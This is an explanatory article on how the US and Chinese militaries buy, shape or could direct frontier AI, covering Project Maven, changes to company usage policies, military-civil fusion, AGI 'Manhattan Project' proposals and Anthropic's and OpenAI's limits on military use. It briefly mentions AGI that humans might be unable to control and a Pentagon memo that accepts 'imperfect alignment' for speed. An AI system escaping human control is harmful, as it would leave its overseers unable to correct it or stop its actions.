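# Military involvement in frontier AI development in the United States and China

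## What military involvement in frontier AI means

Military involvement in frontier AI is the role that armed forces and intelligence agencies play in building, testing and using the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In the United States and China, which lead the field, civilian companies build those systems, mostly with private money and for private customers. This is unusual for a technology of obvious military value. Governments paid for the first atomic bombs and spy satellites and decided who could have them, but to get frontier AI the armed forces have to deal with companies that have many other customers.

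Some observers claim that military leaders and civilian AI researchers in both countries work together on advanced AI more than the public knows. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in war, made this claim about the United States in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, a report on contract documents that the outlet had sued to obtain. She said the leading AI companies were "far more closely integrated into DOD AI development than previously understood". (DOD is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.) *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, argues that the Chinese government removed its policy of pooling civilian and military technology from its public documents but kept pursuing it.

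The claim that a military works with an AI company leaves open what the officers and engineers do together. It could describe an army office that pays for chatbot accounts or a general who decides what goes into a training run.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write code, translate, read images and plan a task. Only a handful of companies can afford to train such a system from scratch. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office uses "frontier" in much the same sense, and its contract announcement described frontier AI companies as those that lead development of the most advanced models (CDAO, 2025). Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but is now far behind it. The term also excludes a great deal of military AI. For example,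 software that identifies trucks in drone footage may help to kill people without being a frontier model, and evidence about such software does not apply to frontier models.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Frontier models exist by definition, because some model is always the most capable of its day, but AGI is a goal, and people disagree over whether any system has met it. Security scholars plan around it anyway. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House, considers whether the worst danger lies in the ambiguous years before AGI or in the race to build it. An article in The Wire China argued that China's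 top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target. If that is right, the Chinese military could be helping to build frontier models without helping to build AGI.

### Buyer, co-developer, supervisor, director

A military can play four roles in a technology that civilians develop, and history has a fairly clean case of each.

A military that acts as a buyer takes the finished product. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory completed a supercomputer built from roughly 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles, chosen because they were cheaper than comparable hardware. That same year Sony issued a software update that removed the option to run Linux, which the laboratory relied on. The Air Force had no say in Sony's decision. It could refuse the update on the consoles it owned, but it could no longer count on replacements.

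A co-developer helps to adapt or test the product. For example, the US Navy helped develop the P-8 Poseidon, a submarine-hunting aircraft made by adding sensors and a weapons bay to the Boeing 737 airliner. The Navy set the requirements, paid for the redesign and had its own test crews fly the early aircraft, but this work hardly affected the ordinary 737. Military co-development of AI is more likely to affect the civilian product, since a company that learns to make a model better at intelligence analysis may put the same improvement into the model it sells to everyone.

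A military agency acts as a supervisor when it checks a product before release. In the 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that the US government wanted as a national standard for protecting unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, examined the design first. The NSA did not employ the designers, but it persuaded IBM that a shorter key was adequate, and the shorter key made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. It also had IBM keep quiet about a powerful method of attack that the design resisted, which outside researchers did not publish until about 1990.

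A military acts as director when it both funds and commands the work. The standard case is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. From 1942 the US Army, under General Leslie Groves, chose the sites, controlled a budget that reached about $2 billion, enforced secrecy and picked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to run the laboratory at Los Alamos. Most of the scientists were civilians, but the Army decided what they would build. The Wire China noted that some American commissions and think tanks have called for an "AGI Manhattan project". They are invoking this arrangement, whether or not they want every part of it.

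The roles differ in how much influence they give the military over the developer, which depends partly on how users get access to the model. Many companies keep their best models closed, so customers send requests to a model that the company or its cloud partner runs and never get a copy. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. A military can alter such a model and use it for years on a network with no internet connection, and the developer may never find out. The licence may forbid military use, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it on a machine it cannot reach. In a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall said that Chinese researchers had adapted American open-source AI for military use. If they did, that would give the Chinese military a useful tool but no influence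 over the American company that made it.

Distillation weakens the connection further. An engineer asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without anyone obtaining the original parameters. A closed developer can try to detect and block this, but it has no control over a copy made despite those efforts, and the copier gains no control over the original.

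Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, is an example of a company whose products the military uses but which it does not control. In August 2025, Unitree said that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made every military modification to its machines. An analysis in War on the Rocks largely accepted this, arguing that the military had gained access to Unitree's products through channels that needed no direct order, classified contract or consent from the company.

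A ministry that pays for a training run, owns the computers or can block a release can change what the developer builds next. A report that soldiers use a model does not by itself prove that the military has this influence. Proving it requires evidence such as a budget line for training, a contractual requirement about the model's behaviour, officers on the design team or a right of veto.

### From patron to customer in the United States

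The Pentagon began as a funder of AI research. In 1958 the US Navy showed the press the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed with funding from the Office of Naval Research. It was a distant ancestor of today's neural networks. Through the 1960s and 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), paid for much of the country's AI research, especially at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In the early years it let researchers choose most of their own problems. In the 2010s, companies with advertising and cloud-computing revenue began to outspend and outhire everyone else, and the Pentagon had to turn to them.

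Project Maven was the first big test of that relationship. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017, formally named the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, according to The Washington Times (2018). Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* listed its work as data labelling, video processing, and object detection and classification. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. The deal was small, but BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Google's cloud executives saw it as leverage for winning more lucrative defence contracts.

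Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's part in March 2018. Staff wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. The first counts put the letter's signatures at about 3,100. By June, Fortune (2018) reported more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations. Some employees, including Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, supported selling services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on.

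Google remained open to military work, though people often remember this episode as its exit. The Intercept (2018) noted at the time that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. A week later Google published a set of AI principles, and AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) quoted Pichai as saying that work with governments and the military would continue in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google ruled out weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", along with surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms", in wording that Data Center Dynamics later reproduced.

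The Pentagon remained interested in AI after Google left Maven. Its Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had likened the race to adopt AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s (The Intercept, 2019). Maven continued without Google, and the Maven Smart System is now one of the platforms through which the Pentagon gives its staff access to generative AI models.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policies kept a rule against harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (The Intercept, 2024) drew attention to the change, which OpenAI had not announced. A spokesman first said the rewrite was meant to make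 the policies clearer, then added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work and cited a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as nobody there worked on a weapon, narrowly defined. Her reading is consistent with both the new wording and the DARPA plan.

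It is hard to say how much the old ban achieved. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on the company's platform suggested that military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. The ban's deletion shows that OpenAI wanted defence business, but not that anyone at the Pentagon was involved in developing its models.

Google removed its own pledge on 4 February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, cited a global competition for AI leadership, declared that "democracies should lead in AI development" and called on companies and governments to build AI that supports national security. Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with a promise to weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights. It also said it would consider whether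 an engagement needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on general-purpose, widely available technology. This is roughly the difference between a military that co-develops AI and one that buys it, and Google did not rule out either.

By spring 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, but Google kept the deal. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, attributes this to layoffs that weakened the staff and to Google's closure of many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Closing the lists could also affect how much the public hears about military work, because employees made Maven a public controversy.

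The key US government office is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), set up in 2022. Its stated mission is to speed up the adoption of data, analytics and AI, which suggests buying technology rather than developing it. But when it announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, it also spoke of developing new AI workflows with them, which is closer to co-development. The deals used other transaction agreements, a type of government contract that most procurement rules do not cover. Congress created the authority for NASA in 1958 and later extended it to the Pentagon. These agreements let an agency pay for a prototype quickly and negotiate who owns the results. If the first award was competitive and the prototype works, the agency can move to a production contract without a new competition. This suits companies that have never sold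 to the military and do not want to learn its procurement rules. It also means a purchase can easily turn into joint development.

The NSA uses AI in intelligence work and advises on security. In 2023 it opened an AI Security Center to help protect American AI systems from foreign theft and attack. Besides the four companies in the July 2025 deals, Meta also trains large models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia supply much of the computing these developers depend on.

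### Military-civil fusion and the 2017 plan in China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In April 2024, Xi dissolved the PLA's Strategic Support Force and moved its network operations into a new Cyberspace Force. Like the Pentagon, the PLA buys much of its AI from outside suppliers, but the policy behind its dealings with civilians covers much more than procurement.

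That policy is military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the military so that each strengthens the other. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* traces it to an older, narrower idea, civil-military integration, which concentrated on defence technology. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, called for a path of fusion "with Chinese characteristics" in 2007. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017, according to an article in War on the Rocks, he set up a central commission to guide it, with himself as chair. Fusion covers logistics, personnel and wartime mobilisation as well as research. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* presents the policy as partly based on American practice.

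Six months after Xi took charge of the commission, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its best-known target is for China to become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In a short section on the military, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls for regular channels of communication among research institutes, universities, companies and military industry, for two-way transfer of technology, and for AI that supports command decisions and defence equipment. Local governments took this up. A translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that the city of Tianjin drafted its own action plan for fusion projects in "intelligent technologies" to meet the national requirements.

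The State Council's 2017 plan says it will "encourage" civilian researchers to join major defence projects, and it leaves the choice of technical direction mainly to companies. American officials have described a much harsher policy. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese firms must share technology with the military under penalty of law. The plan's section on the military contains no such duty, though other Chinese laws may. The plan also predates today's large language models and focuses on speech and image recognition, robots, swarms and self-driving vehicles. It is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted from AI in general, but weak evidence of who now shapes frontier models.

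The phrase "military-civil fusion" then began to disappear. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and neither of the two most recent Five-Year Plan outlines, of March 2021 and March 2026, mentions it. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat, attributes this to loud American criticism that threatened to harm Chinese companies and researchers. It argues persuasively that the policy survived. The Party charter still listed fusion as a strategy after its 2022 revision, and provincial fusion offices have stayed open. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power*, described a successor project, an "integrated national strategic system", under the same central commission. This evidence shows that the institutions still exist. However, the detailed cases in the Diplomat article come from undersea research,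 such as a naval laboratory in Qingdao that removed "military-civil fusion" from its name and continued its work. None involves a company that trains frontier models.

Those companies are mostly young and private (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi) or divisions of large consumer-technology groups (Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counted four Chinese models among the six most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between many companies' models. That ranking covers only one service, whose customers care a lot about price, but it does mean that an account of the frontier has to include Chinese firms. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a PLA unit or anyone at the Pentagon can download one and run it on a closed network without a contract.

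## The case for putting the armed forces inside frontier AI development

An army that downloads an open-weight model gets a useful tool but no influence over how developers build the next one. Some people in Washington and San Francisco think the American state needs that influence. They argue that advanced AI will decide who holds military power, that a rival will build it whatever the United States does, that private companies cannot stop a foreign state from stealing it, and that only an elected government may decide how force is used. They conclude that the state has to be more than a customer.

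Writers who have made this case agree on much of the reasoning but differ widely on how much of the work the state should take over.

### How much the state would take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, would go furthest. He became widely known in June 2024, according to Fortune (2025), when he published a 165-page essay online called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He does not expect the military to employ the researchers directly, though he allows that it might. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed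 Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government. He says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but he spends most of the chapter defending the project as the only sane option.

That November, Congress received a similar proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which it had created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges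 a supplier to fill those orders before any others. Despite the program's name, these measures would make the government a very large customer with priority over others, without putting military officers in charge of laboratories.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has asked for less control over development and more over use. On 9 January 2026 he signed the Department of War (2026) strategy for AI, a six-page memo that orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. By this he means redesigning military work as if today's AI had existed from the start, not adding AI to old routines. He names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and six months to show something to users:

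- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, for everything from planning campaigns to the "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up combat simulation.
- Open Arsenal is an attempt to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
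- Project Grant concerns deterrence, and Hegseth explains little more than that.
- GenAI.mil puts commercial models in the hands of three million soldiers and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Two of the memo's demands apply directly to the AI companies, and both concern finished models. Hegseth wants the companies' newest models on military networks within 30 days of public release. He also gave his procurement chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, arguing that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", he credits America's lead in commercial AI to small teams competing with one another. The public text never mentions AGI, but the memo also has a classified annex.

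Only one passage concerns how companies build their models. Hegseth bars models with ideological "tuning" and orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for purchases. Developers tune models during training, so a company that wants the contract may have to train its model differently. That gives the buyer some influence over development, but much less than the government Aschenbrenner describes would have.

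Hegseth's memo has had practical effects. The Department of the Navy has issued its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet. Infobae, following an investigation by Wired, reported that the memo supplied the themes for one of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing schemes. The Pentagon used the scheme under the Biden administration to seek products that promoted a culture of responsible AI, and now uses it to seek technology that increases lethality and agents that help select targets.

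### AI as the decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He argues that once AI can do AI research, a developer can run many copies of it (he imagines a hundred million), make a decade of progress in a year and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. Its owner could then design new weapons, break into an enemy's networks, or build drone swarms stealthy enough to destroy nuclear forces in a first strike. He writes that a lead of months could then decide a war. Hegseth makes the milder claim that AI will change the character of military affairs over the next decade.

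*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, compares AI with electricity, steel and computing. Every modern army depends on these technologies, yet private firms developed and spread most of them while governments remained customers. The atomic bomb was a single product with a few very difficult steps that a government could guard. If AI is more like electricity, an input to thousands of different products, then a state can keep its weapons secret without owning the source of the AI inside them.

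This reply works well against the milder claim, because all seven of Hegseth's projects treat AI as an input to something else. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who thinks automated research will let a country turn a lead of a few months in AI into a lead of ten years. A country that built power stations a few months early could not use them to get ten years ahead in building more. The disagreement is about how fast automated research would compound, and the history of electricity cannot settle it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 for AGI, but the military argument would still hold if AGI came later, as long as automated research did not compound slowly.

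### The Chinese version

Chinese officers have argued for years that AI will decide wars. In January 2019, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University called AI a key "war-winning mechanism" in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper (The Washington Times, 2019). The PLA calls warfare of this kind "intelligentised". *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* (Kania, 2021) explains that Chinese military leaders expect it to replace today's "informatised" warfare and see the change as a chance to equal and even overtake the US military.

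The fullest recent survey of this writing is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026), which reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in journals and newspapers with PLA ties. PLA doctrine has three stages. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons in large numbers, informatisation connects them and collects their data, and intelligentisation uses AI to manage that data, speed up decisions and automate the weapons. In 2020 Xi tied the three stages to his goal of a world-class military by the middle of the century, and in March 2025 he told military delegates to "accelerate the development of new quality combat power". A professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote of opening "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries".

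Most of the articles advocate much narrower uses of AI: shortening kill chains, combining information from different services, coordinating groups of machines and moving supplies. One major general promised "instant kills". Wang and colleagues concede that what officers publish may not match what units do. Still, the published programme looks a lot like Hegseth's. The PLA also draws lessons from American wars. According to Liu in the South China Morning Post, a PLA Daily commentary published after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran cited the campaign as proof of AI's military value and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster.

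The Chinese leadership also has a case for concentrating national resources. The Party has long held that a socialist state can mobilise the whole country for a few great tasks, and it cites its atomic bomb as proof. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to apply this system to AI, emphasising self-reliance and practical applications. The largest effort so far has gone into chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow testifying to a House committee, called China's drive for a self-sufficient semiconductor industry "Manhattan Project-like" and said that American export controls had sped it up. Better domestic chips would help both the PLA and the AI companies, but paying for chip factories does not by itself let the state choose what anyone trains on the chips.

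Little of this writing looks ahead to AGI. The clearest exception is Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), which took up a full page of PLA Daily. Both men belong to the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI would speed up science as well as improve existing weapons. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly, but Rong and Hu are more pessimistic about the consequences. They warn that if AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence and war becomes more likely. They also warn that AGI could make commanders overconfident and that humans might be unable to control it. They want China to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with AGI and to keep AI under human control, but they do not propose a Chinese AGI programme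 or discuss who should build one. The article's English translator found no follow-up in later PLA writing, and Wang and colleagues found that the articles they reviewed paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or escalation.

### Whether China would build AGI anyway

When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its 2024 recommendation, Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story carried by ThePrint. The commission was more cautious in its own findings. It judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and its summary of findings on AI did not mention a Chinese AGI programme.

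Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. Some of the evidence that China is racing toward AGI depends on translation, since the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has also shifted its emphasis. In 2025 its top recommendation was a new economic-statecraft agency, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its March 2026 report, *Two Loops* (2026), repeated the old definition of AGI but focused mainly on the data that Chinese factories generate when they use open models.

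Supporters can reasonably reply that a Chinese company could reach AGI without an order from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Chan put the best Chinese models only several months or more behind the American ones. Outside researchers also cannot see much of what the Chinese defence sector is doing. The premise therefore holds in a weak form, which is that Chinese companies are close behind the American frontier. That is enough for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he thinks months could be decisive. The commissioners need a stronger premise, because they asked for a crash programme to win a race to AGI, and Beijing may not be trying to get there first.

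### Theft

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is almost enough on its own to justify a government project. A model's weights (its parameters) are a file, and a spy who copies the file has the model. He argues that no private company could prevent the theft of its weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Protection would require extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities and physical defence of the data centres. The 2025 paper *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

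There is solid public evidence of distillation, a lesser form of copying. Chan cited accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of large distillation campaigns, which Anthropic attributed to several Chinese laboratories. Chan thought distillation did not fully explain Chinese progress. The American companies have begun sharing information with one another to fight distillation.

The danger of theft is a good reason for the state to supervise security at AI companies but a poor one for directing their research, because a government can protect a company's secrets without deciding what the company makes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, requires the owners of American nuclear power stations to keep armed guards, and it stages mock attacks to test them. Congress could give a civilian agency similar powers over AI data centres, with intelligence officers to warn of foreign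 spies. Most of the measures Aschenbrenner lists would fit within such a system. He asks for "extensive cooperation" from the intelligence community, which is much less than military command of research. Military command also did not stop theft from the Manhattan Project, his recurring example. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

### Who may decide how force is used

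Aschenbrenner argues that an elected government should control superintelligence, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Democracies settled long ago that elected governments should control the most powerful weapons, and he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful of all. He thinks a chief executive who commanded it might be able to overthrow the government, and might not need the staff to cooperate, since AI would have replaced most of them. He has no faith in companies' internal checks, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, only for him to return within days.

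Hegseth's contract language applies the same principle to today's models by having the law, rather than the supplier's terms of service, set the limits on military use. This rule soon led to an open dispute with Anthropic.

But the armed forces are only one part of an elected government. In letters to AI companies that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released in March, six Democratic senators called Hegseth's strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance, including legal oversight and testing. The senators support military use of AI, but they argued that Congress has the final responsibility for setting limits and that companies may reasonably insist on safeguards until it does. Hegseth's memo also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, so the Pentagon can relax many of its own rules without asking Congress.

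A secret project could weaken elected control further. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AGI project. He is right to worry about this, and his premise supports governing powerful AI through laws, courts and congressional oversight. Military involvement provides that kind of governance only if those institutions can see what the military is doing.

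### What the view has to show

The argument justifies going as far as state direction of frontier development only if a lead of months can grow into a lasting military advantage. If it cannot, security rules and ordinary legislation deal with most of the dangers the argument's supporters describe, and the Pentagon can keep buying AI from private developers.

They would also have to show that state direction would protect the American lead. Private companies built that lead while competing with one another, and Hegseth himself credits the competition. Aschenbrenner's merger would end much of that competition. The wartime precedent is of limited help because the Army in 1942 did not have to take over a thriving commercial industry.

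Finally, the case depends on the government using its position well. Aschenbrenner wants officials who might delay a training run by three months because safety tests looked ambiguous, and he admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent. In the Department of War memo, Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI usually means getting a system to do what its makers intend. If he means that, the memo implies that the Pentagon would lean toward proceeding when safety tests are ambiguous.

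## The case for working with the military within limits

Some companies that supply the Pentagon reject Hegseth's rule that only the law should limit military use of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both want democratic governments to have frontier models for defence, but each says there are a few uses it will not support.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the general argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks democracies can resist autocracies in the age of AI only by matching them militarily. Like Aschenbrenner, he worries that whoever leads in AI may become very hard to catch. But he also thinks a democratic government could use AI against its own people. An army or secret police normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse an order, but very few people are needed to operate AI tools. His rule is to use AI for defence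 "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

Other premises explain why the developer should be the one to refuse. Today's models make unpredictable mistakes, and the people who trained and tested a model have usually seen more of its mistakes than a procurement officer has. The law has also fallen behind what AI can do. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. This used to be pointless because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. An agency's promise to obey the law therefore protects people less than it used to.

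### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic set out its limits publicly on 26 February 2026, after the Pentagon demanded that it accept any lawful use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge later overturned the designation.

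Amodei's main example on surveillance is that agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for everyone. Amodei considers this use of AI incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. He does not object to lawful foreign intelligence work.

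Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei refuses to support fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without any human involvement. His main reason is that current models are not reliable enough. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he gave the examples of a weapon shooting a civilian or firing on its own side. He also worries about who would control such weapons, because if one person could command ten million drones, no soldier would be in a position to refuse an unlawful order.

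The refusal on fully autonomous weapons could be temporary. Amodei accepts the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and says that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous ones. He says he offered to help the Pentagon develop and test them, but officials were interested only if the Pentagon could use the weapons without restriction from the start.

The two exceptions leave much military work open. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of what the Pentagon wanted, and his statement lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the current uses. The exceptions are also narrower than the concerns in his essay, in which he called mass propaganda against a country's own people as illegitimate as mass surveillance and urged extreme care over AI that makes strategic decisions. The February statement doesn't list either as something Anthropic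 refuses.

### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July 2026. David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, helped run the process that led to them. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade the law or official oversight. High-stakes decisions include the use of force, arrest, detention and the denial of essential services.

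OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), also repeats three restrictions from the company's existing Pentagon contract: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI calls these "consistent with" the new principles, but the principles are less strict about weapons.

Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to a stretch of front line for two hours with orders to destroy any tank they find. The commander has chosen the target type, area and time, but nobody approves the individual strikes. The contract restriction appears to forbid using OpenAI's models to run this mission. OpenAI's principles could allow it after extra scrutiny, because they say that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Anthropic would probably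 refuse, although a lawyer could argue that a commander who sets the boundaries has not left the loop "entirely". A future contract could omit the ban on directing autonomous weapons and still comply with OpenAI's principles.

The principles are close to the Pentagon's own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. OpenAI is therefore asking for little beyond what the Pentagon already requires of itself, though the principle would still apply if the Pentagon weakened its directive.

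OpenAI sets a stricter standard than Anthropic for strikes that a human approves. It says human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to the system or lack time to check it. Amodei's February statement contains no such standard. OpenAI's rule on arrests, detention and services also covers decisions that Anthropic's two exceptions do not.

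Anthropic's position on surveillance is clearer than OpenAI's about the hardest case, an agency that buys location records in bulk under current law. OpenAI forbids "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection, analysis or monitoring, but the agency could say that it has authority and follows some constraints. Amodei gives this practice as an example of what he opposes, though he does not say how many people an agency must watch before surveillance counts as "mass". OpenAI, however, specifies that its protection covers everyone within a government's jurisdiction, not only its citizens. Both companies allow foreign intelligence work, so neither limit gives people abroad much protection.

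OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up like "case law" and make the principles clearer. But courts publish their judgments, while OpenAI promises only to share these precedents within the company, subject to security rules, so outsiders may never learn what "appropriate" has come to mean.

### A private veto

Jo Ling Kent, who interviewed Amodei for CBS hours after Hegseth announced the designation, pointed out that Boeing builds military aircraft without telling the armed forces what to do with them. She asked why Americans should trust the head of a private company, rather than the federal government, to make such decisions. Aschenbrenner's argument for elected control also applies to limits set by companies.

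Amodei answered that a private company may decide what it sells, and that the Pentagon can go to another supplier if it dislikes the terms. One company cannot block a use by refusing it while others will agree to it, and The Intercept reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI quickly agreed to put their tools on classified networks. But this argument is weaker when a supplier is harder to replace. In the same interview, Amodei said officers had told him that losing Claude, Anthropic's model, would set them back six to twelve months or longer. The argument would also be weaker if every leading developer refused the same uses. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February, it said several other frontier companies generally shared its limits.

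Amodei also argued that Anthropic is a good judge of what its models can do reliably. That supports his limit on weapons. Boeing similarly tells the Air Force how much stress a wing can take. But it does not support his limit on surveillance, because knowing how a model fails does not show whether the government should be allowed to buy people's location records. That is a political question, and although Amodei controls the product, he has no more authority to decide it than any other citizen.

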